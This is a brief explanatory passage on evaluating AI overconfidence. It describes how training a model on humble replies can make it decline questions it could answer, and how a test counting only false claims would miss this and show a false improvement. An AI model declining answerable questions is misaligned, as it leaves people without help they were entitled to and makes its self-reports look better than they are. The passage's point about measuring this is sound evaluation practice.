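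Training a model on humble replies to reduce its overconfidence may teach it to decline questions it could answer. A test that counts only false claims would still show an improvement, since a model that says "I don't know" makes fewer of them. To find out whether the model's account of itself has become more accurate, developers also have to count the answerable questions it declines.
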